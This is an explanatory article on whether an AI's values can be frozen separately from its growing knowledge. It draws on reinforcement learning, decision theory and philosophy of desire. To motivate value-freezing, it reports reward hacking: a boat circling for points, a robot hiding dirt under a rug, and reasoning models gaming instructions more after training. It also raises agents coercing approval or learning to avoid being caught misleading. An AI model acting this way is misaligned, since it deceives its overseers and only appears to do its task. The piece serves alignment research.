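# Whether values and knowledge can be separated in brain-like learners

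## How a brain-like learner works and why some would freeze its values

A brain-like learner is an animal or artificial agent that learns a model of the world and learns from reward throughout its life. People and rats are examples. Nobody has yet built an artificial one with human abilities, but some AI safety researchers expect that somebody will, and a few of them have proposed freezing its values at some point while its knowledge keeps growing. This proposal assumes that values and knowledge are separate enough inside the learner that an engineer could freeze one without freezing the other. Whether they are depends on how learning algorithms and brains work, and existing answers conflict.

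### The parts of the agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The world model is a learned structure that predicts what is true and what would follow from an action. The reward function is a built-in signal that scores what happens, for example pain as bad and food when hungry as good, and experience does not change it. The critic, which textbooks also call the value function, is a learned part that predicts how much future reward to expect, given the current state or plan. The planner proposes courses of action and uses the world model to predict where each would lead.

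Reward and value are easy to confuse. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgment of how good a situation is. A state that brings no reward can still have a high value because rewarding states regularly follow it.

Suppose a hungry rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored before. Its world model turns sights and smells into an internal description of the situation: this is the fork, the left corridor is open, and the stomach is empty. Each element of that description is a feature. The planner tries out the thought "turn left", and the world model predicts a corridor and then a box of food. The critic scores this imagined course, say with a 4. The planner then tries "turn right", and the world model predicts a corridor with a water spout at the end. The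 critic gives that a 1, since the rat is not thirsty. The rat turns left because that option scored higher.

The reward function played no part in that choice. It acts afterwards, when the rat eats and the built-in circuitry registers that eating was good. Sutton and Barto say more generally that agents choose by value, and that reward matters to the choice only because it shaped the values beforehand. So to find what the rat wants at any given moment, we should look at the critic.

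### The temporal-difference update

The critic starts out ignorant and has to learn its numbers. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, and Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives its simplest rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has arrived in, and r is the reward it collected on the way. V(s) is the critic's current estimate of future reward from s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than sooner ones. The arrow means that the new value replaces the old one.

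The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error. It compares the critic's estimate of the value of s with a better-informed estimate, which is the reward the agent received on leaving s plus the discounted value of its new state. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the error the critic corrects at each update.

Suppose the rat's critic values the left corridor at 4 and the food box at 10, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. The rat walks down the corridor, finds no food on the way (so r is 0), and reaches the box. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The critic adds a tenth of that to the corridor's value, raising it to 4.5. If the box keeps its value, the next trip raises the corridor's value to 4.95, and many more trips bring it close to 9.

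This correction happens before the rat has eaten anything. Sutton and Barto illustrate the same feature with a commuter, using minutes of driving in place of reward. The driver leaves the office expecting to need 30 minutes to get home. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35. The first estimate was therefore 10 minutes too low (5 + 35 − 30, with no discounting). At a learning rate of one half, the driver would raise that estimate to 35 before getting home, because of a fact about the weather.

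Freezing the critic means setting α to 0 for the critic alone. The bracket then drops out, leaving V(s) ← V(s). The corridor's value would stay at 4.5 whether the rat found the box full or empty every day for a month.

The world model has its own learning rate, which stays above zero, and it learns from a different kind of error, the mismatch between what it predicted and what the rat senses. So the rat with frozen values still discovers new passages, and its behaviour keeps changing. If someone walls off the left corridor, the world model stops predicting that a left turn leads to food, and the rat goes right, even though none of its stored values have changed.

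### One algorithm for facts, another for desires

Steven Byrnes (2025) centres an argument on this division of labour in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, writes about "brain-like AGI", a future artificial general intelligence that would work on the same broad principles as the human brain. He claims that such a system and every human brain constantly run two learning algorithms. The first learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans given the agent's current beliefs and desires. The second, temporal-difference learning or something close to it, uses the reward function to update the desires themselves.

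His example of the first algorithm is being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which changes the listener's world model but not their desires. His example of the second is trying a new activity and finding it very pleasant, which creates a new desire. The second algorithm can also remove desires, as when a depressed person finds that old pleasures have become unpleasant and stops wanting them.

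Byrnes adds that a fact alone can still change what someone does, because decisions depend on expected consequences as well as on what seems good. A traveller who has always wanted to see Uganda's capital will buy a different ticket after learning that it is Kampala, even though the desire has not changed.

Byrnes uses "desire" to mean a snap reaction that a thought is good or bad, which he calls valence. In his more detailed model of the brain, valence is the output of one of many learned predictors, called thought assessors. Desire in this sense is different from behaviour. Byrnes wants to visit Paris and has never gone, but the desire is still in his brain and may affect what he does one day. An agent with a frozen critic can therefore do things it has never done, as long as it does them for reasons it already had.

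Kampala is an easy case because hardly anyone has feelings about which city is a capital. Learning that a trusted friend has been lying for years is also learning a fact, but few people's desires would stay the same afterward. The two-algorithm picture can account for this if the first algorithm learns the fact and the change of feeling follows by some further route. That route still needs to be described, because freezing the second algorithm would block the change of feeling only if the route runs through it.

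### Why stop the second algorithm

If the second algorithm keeps running, the critic matches the reward function more and more closely. That would be good if the reward function captured exactly what its designers meant, but Byrnes thinks no one knows how to write such a function for a powerful agent. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, the agent can earn more reward by forcing people to approve.

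This failure is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets an objective as written without bringing about what its author intended. One of its examples is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the agent to finish quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, but the agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

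*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor rewards both equally because it counts only the cells that do not look dirty. After 500 practice runs on the sensor's reward, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24, having covered two patches of dirt and put nothing in the bin.

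The effect also appears outside toy examples. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed their instructions more often after the training, by between 32% and 170%. Language models are not brain-like learners, so this is indirect evidence about a brain-like learner's critic, but it supports the general suspicion that more training on reward brings more gaming.

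Designers have other remedies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which need replacing, from bugs the agent exploits in its surroundings, which need fixing. Osei penalised the robot for covering dirt and for picking it up without delivering it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to its training. The robot stopped using the rug and binned two of the four patches. This fix required knowing both tricks in advance, but a more capable agent may find tricks nobody anticipated. Freezing is appealing in such cases because, although it doesn't fix the flaws in the reward function, it stops the critic from learning that exploiting them brings reward.

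Byrnes discusses several versions. The crudest sets the critic's learning rate to zero everywhere after a fixed time. In another, which he proposed in 2023, engineers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model and edit the critic so that the agent wants it very strongly. They would then either stop further updates or limit them so that no other desire could become as strong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a similar plan in 2022. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about his own plan, mainly because concepts like flourishing change as the agent learns.

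The crude version also helps only if the critic passes through a good stage before it turns bad. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent's results commonly follow that course when it optimises a stand-in for the true reward, with the true reward rising at first and falling later. The paper derives a stopping point from an upper limit on how far apart the two rewards could be, though this sometimes means stopping too soon. In Osei's grid, the true reward of the robot trained on the sensor alone stayed near zero throughout, so freezing at any point would not have preserved an honest cleaner.

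Byrnes expects the second pattern in some of the most important cases. An agent that gets bad marks when people notice it misleading them could learn either "don't mislead" or "don't get caught misleading". He thinks it would learn "don't get caught" first, because people's annoyance is a direct response to catching it. He therefore favours blocking some updates to the agent's desires and allowing others, rather than stopping all of them on a schedule.

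### Why the first algorithm has to keep running

An engineer could avoid the question of separation by freezing the whole agent, knowledge included. Byrnes rules this out because an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. Sutton, now working with Khurram Javed at the company Oak Lab, reaches the same conclusion from what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) summarises it as the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating. Robots often face this problem when, after millions of steps of practice, the lighting changes or an object turns out lighter than expected. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model, by Ying Wang and colleagues, that responds to such mismatches while planning.

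Not everyone accepts that lifelong learning is necessary. Today's language models do without most of it, and according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, many AI researchers think a large enough model could store all the knowledge it needs. If they are right, designers can freeze everything at once, and separating values from knowledge matters much less in practice for AI. But designers can't freeze everything in an agent that has to learn on the job, as people do.

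The proposal is to set one learning rate to zero and keep another above zero, which requires a distinct component for the zero rate to apply to. In the update rule, that component appears to be V. But V is a function of the state s, and Sutton and Barto deliberately leave aside where s comes from, assuming that some earlier process gives the agent a description of its state. In a brain-like learner, the world model produces that description and keeps revising it. The thought assessors take their inputs from the same learned description. Habits, which Byrnes likens to a cache of regular patterns in planning, come from plans the agent made with what it knew at the time.

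People who have proposed such interventions disagree about whether beliefs and desires are stored separately. Byrnes expects two separate but interconnected learned structures, while Wentworth, according to Byrnes, expects a single larger one that contains both. If an engineer sets the critic's learning rate α to zero while the world model keeps learning, are the agent's values fixed, or only a table of numbers whose meaning the rest of the agent can still change?

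## Four senses in which values could be separate from knowledge

Whether values and knowledge can be separated depends on which of four things "separate" means. A learner's values can be separate from its knowledge in some of these senses but not in others.

Values and knowledge are stored separately if an engineer can divide the agent's parameters (its adjustable numbers, or in a brain its synapses) into two non-overlapping groups. The world model's predictions must depend only on the first group, and the second must be used only to compute values. The value computation may still take the world model's output as input.

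Training is separate if the learner corrects its predictions and its values with different error signals or different rules. The rat's training meets this condition because its world model and its critic each learn from a different kind of error. The condition doesn't specify which parameters each error changes.

Values are separate from knowledge in content if someone could write down what the agent values without also writing down what it believes, and could pair that list with any beliefs. "Food when hungry is worth 10" meets this test because it can be true of a rat whether the rat expects food on the left or on the right. "Turning left is worth 9" does not, since it is true only of a rat with particular beliefs about what is on the left.

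Values and knowledge are separate in the sense of control if someone can change or freeze either one while the other keeps working as before. Freezing an agent's values requires that its world model can keep learning without altering them. A claim of control should also include a time span, because a freeze that works for an afternoon may fail over a year.

No sense entails all the others. A network with one shared body and two outputs, one predicting the next sight and the other predicting reward, has separate training but not separate storage, because both errors change the same weights. If a network is trained to copy a planner's choices in many different mazes, the planner's list of aims still describes the copy. But the copy learned from a single imitation error, and none of its weights corresponds to an item on the list. Control can also exist without separate storage. An engineer might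 retrain a shared network after every new fact until it scored a long list of outcomes as it did before. If that worked, the values would stay the same even though they weren't stored separately. The second of the three toy agents has separate storage without separate content or full control.

### Three toy agents

The first agent is a planner with an explicit table of utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use a formal set-up that fits it well in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A world model lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A table assigns a number between −1 and 1 to what the agent might do or reach. They call this table the reward function, but here it represents the agent's values. A planner takes the table and produces a policy, a rule that gives an action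 for every state.

Suppose the table assigns 1 to food and 0.1 to water, and the world model predicts a 90% chance of food on the left and a 100% chance of water on the right. Going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0.1, so the agent goes left. Someone then swaps the food and the water. After a few trips, the world model has updated its probabilities and the agent goes right, although the table hasn't changed. This agent has all four kinds of separation, but its control has a limit. If the world model learns to distinguish fresh grain from poisoned grain, the table still has only one row for both, and it doesn't determine what value each should get.

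The second agent has a linear critic, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. These weights are called the readout. Suppose the feature "grain ahead" is at 0.9 with a weight of 10, and "cat nearby" is at 0.2 with a weight of −20. The value is 9 − 4 = 5. If the world model then learns something that raises "cat nearby" to 0.4, the value drops to 1 even though the readout is frozen. We would want that drop if a cat really is nearby. But if the feature has come to respond to any furry animal, the agent will also assign a lower value when a rabbit is nearby, with the same readout weights as before.

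Values and knowledge are stored separately here, and they are also trained separately, provided that reward errors never adjust the features. Their content is not separate, because "10 and −20" means nothing to someone who doesn't know what the features respond to. Control is separate in only one direction, since an engineer can edit the readout without changing the world model, but letting the world model learn may change the values.

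The third agent is a single network that turns sights and smells directly into a score for each action, with the reward prediction error adjusting every weight. In a maze with food on the left, it learns to score "left" highly, and that score combines the fact that food is on the left with the judgment that food is good. If the food moves, the score falls only after the agent has repeatedly gone left and found nothing. Freezing the network stops it from learning anything more about either where food is or how good it is. Training may have built one part that works like a world model and another that works like a set of values, but nobody designed them in, and finding them would require examining the network's internals.

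| | Planner with a utility table | Linear critic on learned features | One network trained end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| Training | Separate | Separate if reward errors never change the features | Shared |
| Content | Separate | Not separate | Unknown without looking inside |
| Control | Both directions, while the list of outcomes stays the same | Values can change without knowledge, but not the reverse | None by design |

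### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Philosophers have long debated whether values and knowledge have separate content, using the terms desire and belief. David Hume held that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything and so does not represent the world. His modern followers, as Law describes them in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, hold that a person may believe anything at all and still not be moved to act without a separate desire. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that, for Hume, no belief requires a perfectly rational agent to have any particular desire. This amounts to claiming that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs.

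The distinction between values and knowledge is usually explained by "direction of fit", the idea that beliefs should match the world, whereas people try to change the world to match their desires. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, recount Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, he has bought the wrong things, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong.

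Michael Smith tried to turn the metaphor into a definition. Roughly, a belief that it is raining tends to disappear when the person seems to perceive that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and dispose the person to make it rain. This comes close to separate training, since it sorts mental states by what makes them change.

Sobel and Copp think Smith's definition fails on either reading of "perception". If perceiving something includes believing it, he has used belief to define belief. If a perception is only an appearance, the definition gets some cases wrong. An experienced driver who seems to see a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Some desires don't fit the definition either. Sue sincerely wants the 49ers to win, but she switches teams whenever hers starts losing, so her desire disappears in the face of contrary facts, as a belief should. They also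 reject the version on which beliefs merely ought to fit the world, because it relies on the difference it was meant to explain, between a belief being true and a desire being satisfied.

Their circularity objection is weaker against an engineer, who can identify a machine's error signals without first deciding which of its states are beliefs. Sue's case is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to freeze values, because a critic behaves as she does. Learning corrects the critic's estimate for the left corridor to fit the world, as it would a belief, but the estimate also sends the rat down that corridor, as a desire would.

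Some philosophers accept states of this sort. Millikan (1995) points out that the same list can be a shopping list, which the contents of the bag should match, or an inventory, which should match the contents of the bag. She proposes that some representations do both jobs at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. Smith objected, in a debate about moral beliefs, that no state can have both directions of fit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reply that the two directions can belong to different contents. For example, a single state could combine the belief that racism is wrong with the desire for there to be less of it. The same reply works for the critic, whose estimate describes how much reward lies ahead and directs the rat towards it.

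A state that steers behaviour need not represent a goal, either. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls a state a trigger if it reliably produces one specific behaviour, as when a spinal nerve cell makes a muscle contract. For Ward, a state represents a goal only if it can help achieve that goal through different behaviours. The food entry in the utility table meets this standard because it can send the agent left, right or over a wall. A score that produces only left turns looks more like a trigger. If some of what we call an animal's values are triggers, freezing them may preserve movements rather than goals.

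### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If desiring something were just believing it to be good, values would be a branch of knowledge, and to freeze them would be to freeze some beliefs while others kept changing. David Lewis tried to refute a version of this idea in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and a sequel (1996). As Hájek and Pettit set it out, his target is the thesis that for every proposition A there is another proposition Å, which we can read as "A would be good", such that every rational agent satisfies

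V(A) = P(Å)

V(A) is how strongly the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(Å) is the agent's probability that A would be good.

Lewis added an assumption known as Invariance, that learning A doesn't change how much the agent desires A. The thesis has to hold both before and after the agent learns A, so learning A can't change the probability of Å either. This means P(Å) = P(Å | A), so A and Å are independent.

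Ordinary learning can remove this kind of independence. Suppose A and Å are independent and each have probability 1/2, so the four combinations (both true, only A, only Å, neither) each have probability 1/4. The agent then learns that at least one of them is true. This rules out "neither" and leaves the other three combinations at 1/3 each. P(Å) has risen to 2/3, but P(Å | A) is still 1/2, so the equation no longer holds. A rational agent therefore cannot satisfy the thesis, Invariance and the standard rule for updating beliefs all at once.

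The most direct reply is to give up Invariance. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that Invariance is false in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using and in which V measures how welcome a piece of news would be. As a proposition approaches certainty, its desirability approaches that of no news at all. For example, someone almost certain to survive the day gains little from hearing that they will.

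Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep Invariance and restrict the thesis to factual propositions. They treat each possible world as a pair, a factual state and an evaluative state, whose probability is the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a fact then leaves every belief about what is good unchanged, and the thesis and Invariance can both hold. Learning "A or Å" caused trouble because that proposition mixes fact with value. In this model values are beliefs, but their content is separate from factual knowledge. Bradley and List don't claim that every agent's factual and evaluative beliefs are independent in this way, and the two are not independent where facts are evidence about what is good.

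Hájek and Pettit reply by letting Å vary with the agent's state of mind. Lewis thought this too easy, because some proposition will nearly always have the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that on several respectable accounts "good" does depend on the speaker's state of mind. Their reply would be of little use to an engineer, since the proposition that defines what is good may then change whenever the agent learns something. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* also offers two alternatives, adopting a causal version of decision theory or confining Lewis's result to impossibly idealised agents.

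The thesis Lewis attacks has a separate flaw. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. We are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, so the thesis implies that our desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both is about twice as desirable, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An agent therefore needs degrees of goodness as well as degrees of belief. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, a view he thinks Humeans and their opponents can both accept.

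The dispute concerns an equation between two numbers in an ideally rational agent. A brain could satisfy or violate that equation whether it stores its values and knowledge in the same synapses or in different ones.

### Different beliefs and values behind the same preferences

In Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, even a complete list of an agent's preferences is not enough to identify its values. We therefore can't rely on its choices alone to check whether its values stay the same as it learns.

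Every proposition in this theory has both a probability P and a value V, and the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is. Bolker proved that the preferences of a rational agent usually fit many pairs of P and V. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states the theorem, which allows us to replace P and V with

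P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b)/(cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, so that V′ rises whenever V rises. Next, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the proposition that is always true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Finally, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X, so that no probability is zero or negative.

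For a football fan before a match, a win, a draw and a loss have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and values 1, 0 and −1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, all three conditions hold. The first quantity, ad − bc, is 1. The value of T is the average over all three results, which is 0, so cV(T) + d = 1. Finally, cV + d is 1.5 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0.5 for a loss, and it lies between 0.5 and 1.5 for every combination of them.

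| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Win or draw | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.875 | 0.286 |
| Draw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Win or loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Draw or loss | 0.75 | −0.333 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Loss | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The original numbers describe a fan who thinks a win and a loss equally likely and would mind a loss as much as they would enjoy a win. The new numbers describe a fan who thinks a win three times as likely as a loss and finds a loss three times as bad as a win is good. Both fans rank all seven propositions in the same order. Learning a result doesn't reveal the difference either. If both hear that there was no draw, each still ranks the remaining propositions as before.

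Other decision theories are meant to do better. In Leonard Savage's, we could offer each fan a bottle of champagne if the team wins or the same bottle if it loses, and take their choice as a sign of which result they think is more likely. This works only if champagne is worth the same to them after a defeat as after a victory. Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that theories of this type always need such assumptions, and that the assumptions are often implausible. Savage's method can also call for impossible gambles that nobody could really choose, such as Broome's example of a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather.

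Within Jeffrey's theory, preferences fix the probabilities only if the agent's values have no upper or lower limit, which forces c to be 0. Joyce prefers to add a second kind of evidence, the agent's ranking of propositions by likelihood, which makes the probabilities unique if it meets suitable conditions. He sees no reason why preferences alone should reveal beliefs. A Buddhist who has extinguished every desire, for example, can still think some events unlikely.

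Someone who thinks beliefs only summarise preferences could say the two fans are the same. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues against treating representations as psychologically equivalent just because they yield the same preferences. Someone observing behaviour also rarely knows the full preference ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains choices, which makes it more than the choices themselves.

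### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Jeffrey's theory is about rational agents, but real agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer about an agent that may be irrational, even if the observer knows the environment perfectly and can predict the agent's every action. The observer still has to split the agent's policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

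A rat that always turns left toward the food could want food and plan well. It could hate food and reliably choose the worst available action. Or it could want nothing and turn left because its planner produces left turns whatever the reward. We could even say that it wants to do whatever it does, and gets a reward of 1 each time.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, even though most people would choose the first explanation as the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward in any correct pair yields the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair. A few short steps turn the policy into the rat that wants nothing or the rat that wants whatever it does, so these explanations can't be much more complex than the simplest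 pair either. The food-hating rat is about as simple as the food-loving one, since a program can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back.

The proof assumes a programming language in which those steps are short, which seems fair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible account of a human would have to specify a great many biases exactly. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the size of the effect differed between chocolate and wine. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can tell what others want because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

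An engineer can intervene on the rat as well as observe it. If the rat is a machine with a utility table, the engineer can set the entry for food to zero and see whether it still turns left. A planner that turned left to get food will stop preferring left, while a machine that turns left regardless of reward will keep doing so. This test wouldn't distinguish a planner that loves food from one that hates food and chooses the actions it rates worst, but in both cases the engineer has found numbers that can be held fixed. Any separation between values and knowledge in a brain-like learner is a fact about its mechanism.

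## Learned critics that read the world model's features

The linear critic, the second of the three toy agents, can be written in one line:

V(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features that the world model supplies for state s, and w is the readout, a list of weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) describes this weighted sum as the typical alternative to a table with one row per state, which is impractical in many environments and can't generalise from one state to another. In many small and medium-sized applications, designers choose the features beforehand and learning changes only the weights. In deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, learning changes the features and the weights at the same time.

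### Fixed weights, moving values

A brain-like learner resembles the deep networks in this respect, because its world model never stops revising φ. Suppose an engineer freezes w when the features are φ_old, and further learning turns them into φ_new. The value of the same state, with the same sights and smells, changes by

V_new(s) − V_old(s) = w·φ_new(s) − w·φ_old(s) = w·(φ_new(s) − φ_old(s))

This is zero only if the features don't change or their weighted changes cancel out. So the values can change even when the weights are fixed. The more a feature matters to the agent, the more a given change in it alters the values. With a weight of −20 on "cat nearby", a change of 0.1 in that feature moves the value by 2, while the same change in a feature with weight 0 has no effect.

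This movement is welcome when, for example, a cat really is nearby, but not when the "cat" feature starts responding to rabbits. The formula has no term that separates the two cases.

Features move a good deal in practice. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning, using a tool that breaks the network's activity into separate features. At each stage, it compared the model's active features with those of the original model. The overlap (features in both sets as a share of features in either) fell steadily from 1 to 0.716. The largest drift in any one feature was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output, so a critic attached to the end of this network would read the features that moved most. This is poor evidence about how fast a lifelong learner's features would move, because the model was learning from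 reward rather than exploring a world.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance suffers when a critic reads features that are still changing. A learned function read a language model's internal description of a prompt and a response to help shape the reward in training. If such a function's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, then drift of size d in the description can shift the output by at most L × d. When the function read descriptions from a frozen copy of the model, its output hardly varied over 1,000 training steps. The trained model then reached a win rate of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' answers, compared with 87.1% when the function read descriptions from the model as it trained. The loss is modest, but a lifetime leaves far more time for drift than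 one training run.

### When only the code changes

A world model's features can move to different units without the agent learning anything. In the last section's example, "grain ahead" was at 0.9 with a weight of 10 and "cat nearby" was at 0.2 with a weight of −20, for a value of 5. Suppose the two features swap units, and the rest of the world model adjusts so that every prediction stays the same. The frozen readout now computes 10 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.9 = −16. The rat runs from a spot it liked a moment ago, though its beliefs about grain and cats haven't changed.

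This kind of change is a recoding. In general, φ_new(s) = Mφ_old(s), where M is a grid of numbers (a matrix) that mixes the old features into the new ones in the same way for every state. If M has an inverse, M⁻¹, the mixing loses no information and an engineer can repair the values by replacing w with

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap. Every state then has its old value again, because w′·φ_new(s) = w·M⁻¹Mφ_old(s) = w·φ_old(s). For the rat, the repair amounts to swapping the two weights. An engineer who doesn't know M can estimate it by recording the features of many scenes before and after the change. Under a recoding, then, keeping the values fixed requires changing the weights.

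Prediction learning does not prevent recodings, because they leave the predictions equally good. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks whose layers only multiply and add. Many different settings of the hidden layers give such a network the same outputs. When the hidden layers changed at random among these settings, a decoder fitted to the original hidden layer, like a frozen readout, quickly lost accuracy, even though the network still computed the same function.

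The same work points to recordings from several species and brain regions in which neural activity drifts while perception and behaviour appear to stay stable. It suggests that some of this drift may also be recoding. If so, a brain whose readout stopped learning could lose its values within a month, even if nothing significant happened to it in that time.

### A feature that splits in two

A change in what the features mean is harder to deal with. Suppose a world model has a "smile" feature, which is 1 when it detects a smile and 0 otherwise, and the critic gives it a weight of 2. The critic assigns a value of 2 to scene A, where someone is happy and smiling, and also to scene B, where someone poses with a smile for a photograph without being happy. It assigns 0 to scene C, where someone is happy but not smiling.

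The world model then learns that people can smile without being happy and be happy without smiling, so it now needs separate features for happiness and the shape of the mouth. One feature uses the old unit, which still has its frozen weight of 2, and the other uses a new unit, which starts with a weight of 0.

| Scene | Value before the split | If the old unit comes to mean happiness | If the old unit comes to mean mouth shape |
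|---|---|---|---|
| A: happy, smiling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: posed smile | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C: happy, not smiling | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The agent ends up valuing happy people in one case and upturned mouths in the other. The two world models encode the same knowledge, but with the units swapped. Prediction error is equally low either way, and w does not determine which encoding the agent learns, so which unit represents which feature may depend on accidents such as the order in which the agent saw its examples.

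An engineer might try the matrix repair here by looking for weights on the two new features, h for happiness and m for mouth shape, that reproduce the old values. Scene A requires h + m = 2, scene B requires m = 2, and scene C requires h = 0. The only solution is h = 0 and m = 2, which puts all the weight on mouth shape. This preserves every old value, but it keeps the 2 for scene B as if it were a considered judgement, when the old world model couldn't distinguish scene B from scene A.

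The original rewards may not settle the matter either. If the agent had been rewarded only in scenes like A, and not in scenes with neither a smile nor happiness, those rewards would imply only that h + m = 2. The weight could be all on happiness, all on the mouth, or 1 on each. Weights of 1 on each would value the three scenes at 2, 1 and 1.

Robots that learn from people face the same gap. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot has to learn a linear reward, w·φ, from human teaching that leaves the weights of some features undetermined. The robot can identify these features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, and it then asks about them. In the smile example, it would ask someone to choose between scenes B and C. That would work, but the answer has to come from outside the agent, and w has to be unfrozen to use it. The method also assumes that the robot already has a list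 of candidate features, whereas a frozen critic's features may split years after the freeze.

The engineer could at least monitor the critic by having it score the same scenes repeatedly. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) did this with a reward that a robot was inferring from demonstrations, scoring one fixed set of events with every saved version of the reward. The ranking changed quickly at first and then settled. In the smile example, the ranking would change if the old unit came to mean happiness, because scene B would drop below scene C. It would not change if the old unit came to mean mouth shape, which the designers would probably like less.

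### Successor features

The weights of an ordinary linear critic mix facts with preferences. A weight of 10 on "grain ahead" reflects both that the rat likes grain and that seeing grain ahead usually leads to eating it. The method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) separates the two, and is the best case for separation among learned critics.

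They begin with reward instead of value. The features φ now describe what happens in a single step, such as how much food the rat eats and how much water it drinks, and w gives the worth of each, so that r = φ·w. The value Q of taking an action in a state is the expected sum of future rewards, each discounted by another factor of γ. Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken outside the sum:

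Q = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ·w

E is the expected value, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the first and second steps. The list ψ contains the successor features, and each one predicts the discounted total of one feature from now on. Here ψ predicts food and water, and w measures how much the rat wants them. The agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, using each feature in place of reward, and can learn w separately by fitting rewards to features.

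Suppose the rat reaches food on its second step if it turns left and water on its second step if it turns right, with γ at 0.9. With food listed first, ψ is (0.9, 0) for left and (0, 0.9) for right. A hungry rat with w = (10, 1) values left at 9 and right at 0.9. When it becomes thirsty, w changes to (1, 10), the two values swap, and the rat turns right without learning anything about the maze. If someone walls off the food instead, ψ for left falls to (0, 0) while w stays the same. Barreto and colleagues also use hunger and thirst as an illustration, and remark that when either the world or the reward changes, the agent has to relearn only the corresponding part.

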